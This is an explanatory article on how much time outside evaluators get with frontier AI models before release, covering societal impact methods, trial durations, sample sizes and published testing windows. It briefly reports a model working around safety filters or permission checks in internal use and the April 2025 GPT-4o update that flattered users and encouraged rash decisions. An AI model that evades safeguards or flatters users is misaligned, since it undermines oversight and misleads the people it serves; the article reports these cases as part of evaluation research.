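# Time for Societal Impact Assessment Before Frontier AI Models Are Released

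## What societal impact assessment is and where it fits before a release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a handful of other companies build such models and release new ones every few weeks or months. Before a release, the company tests the model and often lets a few outside organisations test it too. Much of this testing looks for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Societal impact assessment instead examines how a model affects people, groups and institutions, whether through bias, dependence, jobs, education or the environment. Many of these effects take longer to measure than the time a company leaves between nearly finishing a model and launching it.

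Suppose an outside research group gets access to a company's frontier model seventeen days before launch. The group wants to know how the model will affect the people who use it and those who don't. How much it can learn by launch depends partly on the time available and partly on the kind of effect it is studying.

### From training run to launch

Pre-training comes first. The developer runs a very large computation in which the model learns to predict text, and often images or sound, from an enormous collection of data. The result can continue a document but makes a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into one: the developer trains the model further, on example answers, human preferences and tasks with checkable results, until it behaves roughly as the company wants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the aim as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in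 Claude's "constitution", the company's written statement of how the model should act. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.)

Both steps determine things an impact assessor would care about. The choice of pre-training data strongly affects which languages a model handles well. OpenAI built new protections for users under 18 into GPT-6 Astra's post-training, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

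Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints (Anthropic's word is "snapshots"). Late in post-training, one or more checkpoints become candidates for release. Outside testers usually come in at this stage, because a candidate already behaves much like the eventual product, though not exactly like it. OpenAI ran some tests of o1, a model from 2024, on a "near-final" checkpoint and afterwards improved how the model followed instructions and formatted its answers. In the *Scope of testing* section of the o1 system card, the company called these changes incremental, noted that the base model had stayed the same, and judged that its earlier frontier testing still applied. That seems reasonable for a test of whether a model knows enough to help with a weapon. It is less obviously reasonable for a study of flattery or emotional dependence, since a little post-training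 might well change a model's manner without changing its knowledge.

Meanwhile, the company's own staff start to use the model, which is called internal deployment. Anthropic's engineers used Claude Fable 5.2 for large software migrations during prerelease testing, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Developers can also set conditions on internal deployment. OpenAI set up alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, as a condition of using Astra internally. It then restricted deployment for a period before making the model more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. OpenAI did this because of security concerns about Astra's skill at cyberattacks and its ability to act on its own.

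Internal deployment seems to offer a way to study how a model affects its users before public release, but so far companies have mostly used it to study the model's behaviour. Anthropic, for example, monitored internal use of the Fable 5.1 model and found it working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show whether staff came to rely on the model too much or whether their jobs changed. Even a good study of those questions would cover only people at an AI company, who don't represent schoolchildren or call-centre workers well.

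Testing by staff and outsiders overlaps with all this. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself. It also gave outside evaluators versions of the model with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and used their findings in its risk judgements and its decision to launch. After testing, a developer decides whether to launch, then usually publishes the system card and releases the model on the same day.

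A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed once the developer has settled on a final checkpoint, and Anthropic's published results come from final snapshots unless the system card notes otherwise. The product around the weights keeps changing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 reports that the model had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that the company largely dealt with this by rewriting the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a user types anything. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and by 11 June it had changed one of its safeguards and revised the card to match.

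Published numbers can also change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI altered some of the figures in its launch post for Astra. A spokesperson then explained that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the exact checkpoint, the software around it and the particular run. That noise hardly matters for a headline score, but it could be as large as the finding in a bias test where two groups of users differ by three points. An assessor therefore has to record the checkpoint, system prompt and date for each result.

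### What counts as a societal impact

There is no official standard for which social effects to evaluate, or how. The most important taxonomy to know comes from Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, which has since become a chapter in an Oxford University Press handbook (2025). They separate what an evaluator can examine in a "base system", meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application for it, from what can only be examined in society. They give seven categories for the base system.

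| Base-level category | Something an evaluator can measure |
|---|---|
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harms | Harmful associations with particular groups in the model's answers |
| Cultural values and sensitive content | Hate speech, or images that a given culture finds offensive |
| Disparate performance | Accuracy by language, dialect or accent |
| Privacy and data protection | Personal information from the training data that the model repeats |
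| Environmental costs | Energy use and carbon emissions |
| Financial costs | The cost of training and running the model |
| Data and content moderation labour | Pay, conditions and psychological support for data workers |

The people- and society-level part has five groups: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; ecosystem and environment.

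An example from each level shows the difference. To test disparate performance, an evaluator asks the model the same questions in English and in Swahili and compares the scores. This requires a checkpoint and a good set of questions, but no users. To study trust, Solaiman and colleagues suggest surveying consumers in several countries about how well they understand and trust what these systems produce, and repeating the survey several times over time. Such a study requires a public that already uses the product and enough time between surveys.

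The base and societal levels of evaluation are connected. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), which applied the seven categories to published evaluation reports, uses bias as an example. Measuring bias in a model's outputs is base-level work, while linking it to systemic discrimination requires a societal study. A base-level result is a warning that harm may follow, but whether it does depends on who deploys the model and for what.

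More time before release would help with only some of the seven categories. Three of them, energy, money and labour conditions, have little to do with access to a checkpoint. The evidence for these is in meter readings, invoices and contracts, so outsiders would learn little from another month of testing and more from disclosure. Reuel and colleagues make a related point, that only developers can report with authority on matters such as moderation labour, costs and infrastructure.

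Solaiman and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat all categories as equally important, but some are much harder to assess before a release. They acknowledge that the people- and society-level part has few case studies and depends heavily on how companies deploy their systems. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, similarly treats the effect on society, the economy and the natural environment as a separate target of evaluation. Its examples include the labour market, cheating on school assignments and the water that data centres take from nearby sources for cooling.

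### The contrast with dangerous-capability testing

Testers use dangerous-capability tests to find out whether a model could give someone serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They set tasks, score the model and compare the result with a threshold. Anthropic concluded from such testing that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. OpenAI placed Astra at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its own safety policy.

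Questions like these are well suited to the weeks before a launch because they concern the most a model can do, a small group of experts can work on them in private, and the answers bear on decisions the company is about to make anyway, such as which requests to block. Societal effects more often depend on what usually happens across many people once habits have formed, and there is no agreed threshold for effects such as too much reliance on a chatbot.

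The boundary is somewhat blurry. Solaiman and colleagues mention cyberattack and weapons tests under concentration of authority. Anthropic, meanwhile, tested whether a version of the Fable 5.1 model without safeguards could run an influence campaign. The model scored within the range of one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. Finding out whether real people would change their minds would have required a people-level study.

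Most published evidence about testing before release concerns security or catastrophic risk, and it is easily mistaken for evidence about societal impact. When Reuel and colleagues collected social impact evaluations, they left out the joint reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, three of the best-known outside testers, because those reports cover other domains such as biosecurity. Policy work is often limited in the same way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets aside both the future of work and the environmental impact of data centres. Developers do some base-level social testing before launch. For example, the Fable 5.1 card includes a standard bias benchmark and a check of political even-handedness alongside its chemical, biological and cyber results. But if a company reports that outsiders had two weeks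 with a model, it is safest to assume that they tested something other than its effects on society.

### The testing window

The time in question has a simple definition:

testing window = release date − date of an evaluator's first access to a usable checkpoint

A model is "usable" when the evaluator can run tests on it. "Release date" also needs a definition, because a launch can take days. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI announced that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. The sensible choice is the first day customers can use the model, with a separate note of when everyone can.

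A window measured in calendar days overstates the time available for research. In the invented example of the group with seventeen days, access begins on a Monday and the launch falls on the Thursday of the third week.

- Two weekends take four days, which leaves thirteen.
- Setting up accounts and adapting the group's test software to the new model takes two more. Eleven left.
- The group tests for five days. Then, on the Wednesday of the second week, the company replaces the checkpoint with a better one, and the results so far describe a model that nobody will release. Six left.
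- The company wants the findings in time for the system card, so the last two days go on writing up.

That leaves four days to test the model the public will get (17 − 4 − 2 − 5 − 2 = 4).

This subtraction may overstate the loss. Automated tests can run over a weekend, and the group learned where to look during the five lost days. The company might also argue, as OpenAI did with o1, that the two checkpoints are close enough for the old results to stand. A study with human participants is less flexible, because people who have spent a week with the old checkpoint cannot come to the new one fresh. The subtraction also doesn't account for the fact that findings made just before a launch can still go into the system card but come too late for another round of post-training.

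### Collingridge's dilemma

With six months, the group could run proper experiments with volunteers, but it still could not observe what happens when a whole school system or profession adopts the model, because none has. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in 1980. Early on, society can still control a technology but doesn't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). According to the law article *Social Control of Technological Risks*, society lacks this knowledge early on because effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life.

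A model release fits this fairly well. Before launch, the company can retrain, delay or drop the model, but it has no users to observe. A year later there is plenty to observe, but firms and schools may have arranged their work around the model. The fit is incomplete because base-level tests yield some knowledge early, and software is easier to change late than a motorway or a power station. Anthropic changed a safeguard in two days, for example, though people's reliance on a product is harder to change.

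Collingridge proposed ways for society to act without foreseeing everything. These included keeping several technical options open, preferring reversible decisions, and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with these answers to it. Bommasani and colleagues take a similar approach to frontier AI. They want risk assessment early, while design choices are still open, and a system for reporting harms after deployment, since even a perfectly designed safety policy would not prevent every harm.

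## How long different kinds of impact study take

The hypothetical research group could run a bias benchmark dozens of times in its four usable days, but that is too little time to find out whether people grow lonelier over a month of using the model. The table lists kinds of study from fastest to slowest. Its times are rough estimates based on studies of effects on people rather than security or catastrophic risk.

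| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Rough time | Possible before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmark | A checkpoint, a set of prompts, a scoring rule | A score to compare with other models | Hours to days, once the prompts exist | Yes |
| Expert red teaming | A checkpoint and skilled people | Examples of failures, but not how common they are | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Survey or interviews | People who have used the product | What they report doing and feeling | Days to weeks | Mostly about earlier models |
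| Randomised trial | Volunteers, a comparison group, ethical approval | An estimate of what using the product causes | One to several months | In principle |
| Study of schools or labour markets | Institutions that have adopted the product | Effects on grades, jobs or pay | A school term to several years | Small pilots at most |

### Tests that take days

Automated benchmarks are fast because no step has to wait for a person. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that tested 100 models on 100 prompts. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the replies from 1 to 10 for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as simulated emotion or claims of lived experience. Scores rose by almost a point a year between 2023 and 2025. Anyone with access to a checkpoint could probably repeat the test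 in an afternoon. But the same team had to run a month-long experiment to find out whether such behaviour affects users. Writing a good benchmark also takes much longer than running it, so the method is fast only for problems that somebody has already thought of.

Red teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using both staff and outsiders for this when a model is at the frontier or a new product looks risky. The company also runs what it calls "vibe checks", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The post gives no durations for either. Experts can find problems that no benchmark covers, though a failure found by ten experts is weak evidence of how often ordinary users will meet it. Their findings can also be used in slower studies. In *Investigating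 Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) drew partly on red-teaming data to build automatic classifiers that spot emotional conversations.

A company can survey its users within days by showing them questions in its product. Phang and colleagues did this in mid-November 2024 with an eleven-question pop-up in ChatGPT. They collected 4,076 responses and compared heavy users of the voice mode with randomly chosen voice users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to think of ChatGPT as a friend and slightly more upset when its voice or personality changed. The sample includes only people who chose to answer. Before a release, a survey can ask only about older models or about what people expect, unless the company gives some people early access.

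### Trials with people

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a product, or to something else, so that any difference between the groups at the end should come from the product and not from the kind of person who chooses it. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup? (2026)* gave people a single chatbot session and measured their distress seven days later, which suits a treatment meant to work in one sitting. Trials that measure dependence and loneliness need people to use the product repeatedly, and researchers seem to have settled on about a month. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use (2025)* compared three weeks of using the companion chatbot Replika with three weeks of playing word games, and reports that earlier studies lasted three to five weeks.

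The trial with the closest ties to a frontier developer is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants in the United States talked to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and conversation type (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They enrolled 2,539 people and paid $100 for completing the study. After dropouts and exclusions, such as for missing three days in a row, 981 remained.

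On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Those using voice became less dependent on the chatbot than those using text, after allowing for time spent, although this advantage faded with heavy use. The people who talked to the chatbot longest each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. That last result is the most quoted and the hardest to interpret, because participants chose how far to go beyond five minutes, and people who are becoming lonelier may talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change of season could explain the average changes. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that four weeks may be too short to catch longer-term effects. The average participant used the chatbot for 5.3 minutes a day, so the trial mostly provides evidence about light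 use.

Kirk and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether the length of a trial matters, because they compared a month of use with a single session. They altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Then 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, while another 1,506 people had one conversation. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Over the same period, people became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions. After four weeks, the researchers found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

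So a one-day test would have overstated how much people like a warm chatbot and missed the growing attachment. After one week, people who discussed emotional topics already scored 7 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, and after four weeks they scored 10 points higher. A one-week trial would therefore have found this effect but understated it by more than a quarter. It is less clear whether a shorter trial would have missed the increase in sadness. Most of that increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so a shorter trial might have produced a similar jump at its own end.

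### How many people and how many conversations

The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to see. A common rule for comparing two groups, which follows from the formula in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, is:

participants per group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect size)²

A study comparing two groups needs about 16 ÷ (effect size)² people in each group. The effect size is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up from 15.7. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% "power"). An effect of 0.2 standard deviations requires 16 ÷ 0.04 = 400 people per group. Halving the effect to 0.1 quadruples the number to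 16 ÷ 0.01 = 1,600.

By this rule, Fang and colleagues could reliably detect differences of about 0.22 standard deviations between text, neutral voice and expressive voice, which had about 327 people each. Between any two of the nine combinations, with about 109 people each, they could reliably detect differences of 0.38. Adjusting for people's starting scores could lower these figures somewhat. The study could still easily miss an effect of 0.1, and an effect of that size on loneliness could matter a great deal for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

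Rare harms need a different calculation. Suppose a serious harm occurs in one conversation out of 100,000. The chance of seeing no case in *n* conversations is (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ. This falls to 5% at about 300,000 conversations, so a tester needs about that many to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. According to Phang and colleagues, the 981 people in the four-week trial produced 31,857 conversations, roughly a tenth of that number. A sample of that size would have had about a 27% chance of including at least one case.

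OpenAI said in April 2025 that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each had only one conversation a week, this harm would occur 5,000 times a week. A company with live traffic can therefore collect 300,000 conversations very quickly, while a university would need more than 9,000 participants as diligent as those in the four-week trial. Software can cheaply simulate users and generate hundreds of thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone. These would show what the model writes in rare cases, but not how it affects a person. Whether the conversations are real or simulated, someone has to recognise the harm when it occurs.

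### Adding up the time

A simple sum, meant as an illustration and not taken from any published study, gives the length of a trial:

total time = design + ethics review + recruitment + exposure + analysis

Recruitment time is the number of participants divided by the number who can join per day. Exposure time is how long participants spend using the product. A bigger budget shortens recruitment by funding more advertising and higher payments to participants, and it can shorten some of the analysis, but it can't shorten a four-week exposure.

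Ethics review times vary the most. The available figures are from medicine, where the risks are usually greater than in a chatbot study. *Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research (NACR)* gives an average of 51 days for the quicker type of review at one American institution. *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands* gives a median of 98 days for ordinary research but 10.5 days for studies of COVID-19, which suggests committees can move faster when they think a question is urgent.

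A two-group trial that ends with 800 people can detect an effect size of 0.2. To end with that many, researchers would have to enrol about 900 if 89% finished, as in the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues, or over 2,000 at the completion rate of the MIT and OpenAI trial. The table compares a team that starts from nothing with one that has its design and ethical approval ready before the checkpoint arrives. All the durations except the 51 days are invented.

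| Stage | Starting from nothing | Prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 days | 0 |
| Ethics review | 51 days | 0 |
| Recruitment of 900 people | 18 days, at 50 a day | 2 days, at 450 a day |
| Exposure | 28 days | 28 days |
| Analysis | 28 days | 5 days |
| Total | 139 days | 35 days |

A one-week window is too short for this trial, because exposure alone takes four weeks. Rules and proposals for reviewing models include periods of 20 business days and 30 days. Twenty business days are 28 calendar days if there is no public holiday, which is enough for the exposure but leaves no time to recruit participants or examine the data. Thirty days leaves only two days for both. Even the prepared team, which is about as fast as one could hope for, would miss a 30-day deadline by five days. It could fit a two-week trial into either period (2 + 14 + 5 = 21 days), but Kirk and colleagues'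 first-week results suggest that a shorter trial would understate the effects.

The prepared column also assumes a lot of cooperation. An ethics committee would have to approve a protocol for a model that doesn't exist yet. The company would have to keep the checkpoint unchanged for weeks while it let hundreds of strangers talk to an unreleased product.

### Schools and labour markets

Institutions are slower to study than individuals. A trial of Google's Gemini in Sierra Leone took 249 days from ethical approval to report, although its organisers were trying to be quick. The registry entry by Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga (2025), *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, lists ethical approval on 8 September 2025. Classroom use ran from 6 October to 5 December, about a quarter of the total time, with eight weeks of lessons spread over nine because schools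 started at different times. The AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists record their trials, lists 10 December as the end of data collection. The results, Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), are dated 15 May. Google and Fab AI call this much faster than typical impact research.

The trial enrolled 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes. In half the classes, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half of their lessons. The feature asks students questions instead of giving them answers. Scores in those classes rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the others, roughly enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained the most.

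Khawar and colleagues randomised whole classes rather than individual students. Classmates share a teacher and tend to score alike, so 30 of them provide less information than 30 unrelated students. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. The researchers planned for classes of 30 and a ρ of 0.07, which gives a factor of about 3. By the rule of 16, detecting an effect of 0.257 takes 242 students per group. Applying the correction and adding both groups gives about 1,470 students, close to the planned 48 classes of 30. The effect they found was almost exactly the smallest they could reliably detect, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

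A much longer trial, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee through two school years. Randomly chosen year groups used the Khan Academy practice website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their remedial mathematics sessions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research predicts for Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Message records from the second year show that the median student wrote to the tutor on only a third of practice days, which helps to explain the result. The gains were concentrated in that year, when students practised more, so a one-year trial would have found a smaller effect.

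*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a trial at the University of Maryland that randomised 30 instructors, with 2,379 students between them, for one semester in autumn 2025. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course. The estimated drop across all courses was 0.29, with weaker statistical support. Students with the tutor also participated much less in online discussions, assignments and quizzes. However, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities (2026)* reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised written exams, when instructors designed their own uses of AI.

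Averaging these four results into one conclusion about AI tutors would be a mistake, because the students, tools and measures differ. A large part of the effect also seems to depend on what teachers do with the product, which testing a checkpoint would not have revealed, however extensive the tests.

Some products also changed during the studies. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro six weeks into the Sierra Leone trial. Google and Fab AI accepted this change deliberately, reasoning that ordinary classrooms get updates too. That makes sense for testing whether schools should use such tools, but it makes the result hard to attribute to any particular model. Midway through the second year in Tennessee, Khan Academy changed how its tutor opened. The Maryland tutor ran on GPT-4o, which was over a year old when the semester began.

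Labour market effects take even longer to study. A trial can measure whether a worker finishes a task faster with a new model. The employer may then hire fewer people, cut prices or take on more work, depending on budgets, contracts and competitors. The effects appear in employment data only after many firms have made these choices, which will take longer than any plausible pre-release window.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

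In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, a well-documented failure that took only days to notice. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. This was a routine update to an existing model, but it went through several of the same kinds of test that a new model does.

OpenAI said the benchmarks generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, even though people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while. The company had to weigh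 the testers' doubts against the good results, and it launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

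OpenAI's two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy differ somewhat on whether more time would have caught it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which suggests that a longer trial would have helped. In the second, published on 2 May, OpenAI focused on the missing sycophancy test and the testers' warnings, which suggests that it needed a different test.

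The second explanation is more convincing. Two days of full release were enough to expose the problem, so it didn't need months to develop, and a sycophancy benchmark would have taken hours to run. A longer A/B test that still counted thumbs-up clicks might well have given the same wrong result. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people still found the warm versions more engaging after twenty sessions, though the gap had narrowed. The comparison is loose, because warmth isn't the same as flattery. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in training this update, and believes this probably made the model more agreeable, so measuring success with similar feedback was unlikely to reveal the fault.

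Time could have helped in a more modest way. Testers who feel that something is off need a few days to work out what it is, write prompts that bring it out and compare the old version with the new. A company that has already set a launch date has to decide on the feeling alone. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, remarks that odd-seeming models are common in development and that relying on qualitative judgements feels risky. OpenAI afterwards said that it was adding sycophancy tests to its deployment process, that behavioural problems could now block a launch, and that it would sometimes let volunteers try a model first.

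The withdrawal also left open how months of that flattery would have affected people's decisions or friendships, which only a long study could have shown.

### Effects that need mass adoption

Some effects appear only once a large part of society uses a product. If only one translator gets a better model, that translator earns more, but if every translator gets it, the price of translation may fall and all of them may earn less. A trial with volunteers measures the first effect, and could show earnings rising when widespread use would lower them. Trials in schools have the same problem, because teachers may rewrite their assignments, and employers may read grades differently, once nearly every student has a capable assistant.

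Before a release, researchers can only use proxies for such effects. One is to randomise whole groups. Liu and colleagues randomised instructors, so their estimate includes changes in how a whole class behaves, but not in how employers respond to its grades. Testers can also check which of an occupation's tasks a model can do, which shows what employers could automate but not what they will. A third option is to study the previous model in real use and assume that the next one will be similar. That assumption is weakest when the new model can do something new, which is also when people most want to know its effects.

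Perhaps the most promising proxy combines a slow study with a fast one. Kirk and colleagues found that people's attachment to a model peaks when the model is moderately warm. They then used their 100-prompt benchmark to place existing models on the same warmth scale, from −1 for the coldest version to +1 for the warmest. The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, on the warm side of neutral. A tester could run the same prompts on a new checkpoint in a day and get a rough forecast of an effect that takes a month to observe. The forecast might be wrong, because the curve comes from one steered model and British volunteers, and a more capable model could affect people in ways that its warmth score doesn't capture. Researchers would have to repeat the month-long experiment from time to time to check that the forecasts still hold, but they could do so between launches.

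## How much time evaluators have had

Outside evaluators have rarely had a checkpoint long enough to run a month-long trial. Since September 2024, the typical evaluator whose access time is public has had a frontier model for about a week. These evaluators were testing safety and security, not effects on society.

### The documented windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by Michael Chen (writing as miclchen), is a useful public list. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and Chen spot-checked and corrected it. Chen advises readers who need verified information to check the original documents.

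Two of the entries in Chen's list match other documents. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks alone, reported getting access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Chen does, but one week elsewhere. Chen credits the figure of less than a week to "Stein et al.", in a sentence identical to one in a footnote of that paper, so at least one of the list's citations may be wrong.

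The table adds windows from Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) are government bodies. Lengths marked "testing" in the table cover only the time the evaluator spent on the work.

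| Model | Release | Evaluator | Access or testing dates | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment from August 2022 | Not stated; at most about 7 months | System card, via Chen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | External testing groups | Not stated | "A number of weeks" | Technical report, via Chen |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | Red teamers | From early March | About 10 weeks to launch | System card, via Chen |
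| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 12 days' testing; 15-day window | METR report, via Chen |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 6 days' testing; 9-day window | METR report, via Chen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Not stated | About 1 week's testing | METR report, via Chen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | Not stated | 7 days' access | System card, via Chen |
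| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days or three weeks | System card and METR report, via Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Not named | Not stated | 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | From 10 July | 3 weeks' testing; 28-day window | METR; dates via Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | UK AISI from 22 September | Under a week each | Charnock and colleagues; dates via Chen |
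| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | From 4 November | 2 weeks' testing | METR report, via Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | From 13 November | 8 days' testing; 11-day window | System card, via Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | US CAISI | Not stated | 1 week | System card, via Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Not stated | 3 working days | System card, via Chen |
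| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | US CAISI | Not stated | 1 week | System card, via Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Apollo | From 24 January | Under 12 days | System card, via Chen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 8 days' testing | System card, via Chen |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Apollo | Not stated | 3 days' testing | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | SecureBio | From 26 October | 18 days to final report; 22-day window | SecureBio |

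From o1-mini onwards, evaluators had a median of seven days, using testing time where the table has both figures. That is plenty for a bias benchmark but too short for even the well-prepared 35-day trial. GPT-5's window was also too short for the trial, although it is the only window since GPT-4o known to reach the 20 business days that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code of practice.

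The lengths aren't all measured the same way. As Chen warns, access seven days before launch doesn't mean seven days of evaluation. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release. US CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included at least two to three days of red teaming. The two figures for o3 agree if OpenAI's 15 days are working days, or three weeks. Some of the "number of weeks" for Gemini 1.5 Pro probably came after its release, because the testers used a checkpoint from February 2024, which Chen gives as the release month.

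### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and said that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for their evaluations. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the newspaper's statement that testers had six months for GPT-4, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

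The complaints were also about which tests OpenAI ran. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* recounts that OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These involve working with outside experts to train a model further on custom data and see how dangerous it could become. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the company for testing checkpoints instead of the final model.

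OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Software can run more tests per day than it could in 2022, so a shorter window needn't mean fewer tests. But automation helps less with the parts of an evaluation that depend on somebody having a new idea.

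The "six months" for GPT-4 may overstate how long individual evaluators had. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but Chen found no statement of how long any of them had access. Similarly, the ten weeks for GPT-4o is how long the red-teaming programme ran before launch, and individual testers may have had much less. Most of the later figures are for a single organisation, and comparing the length of a whole programme with one group's week exaggerates the fall, perhaps by a lot.

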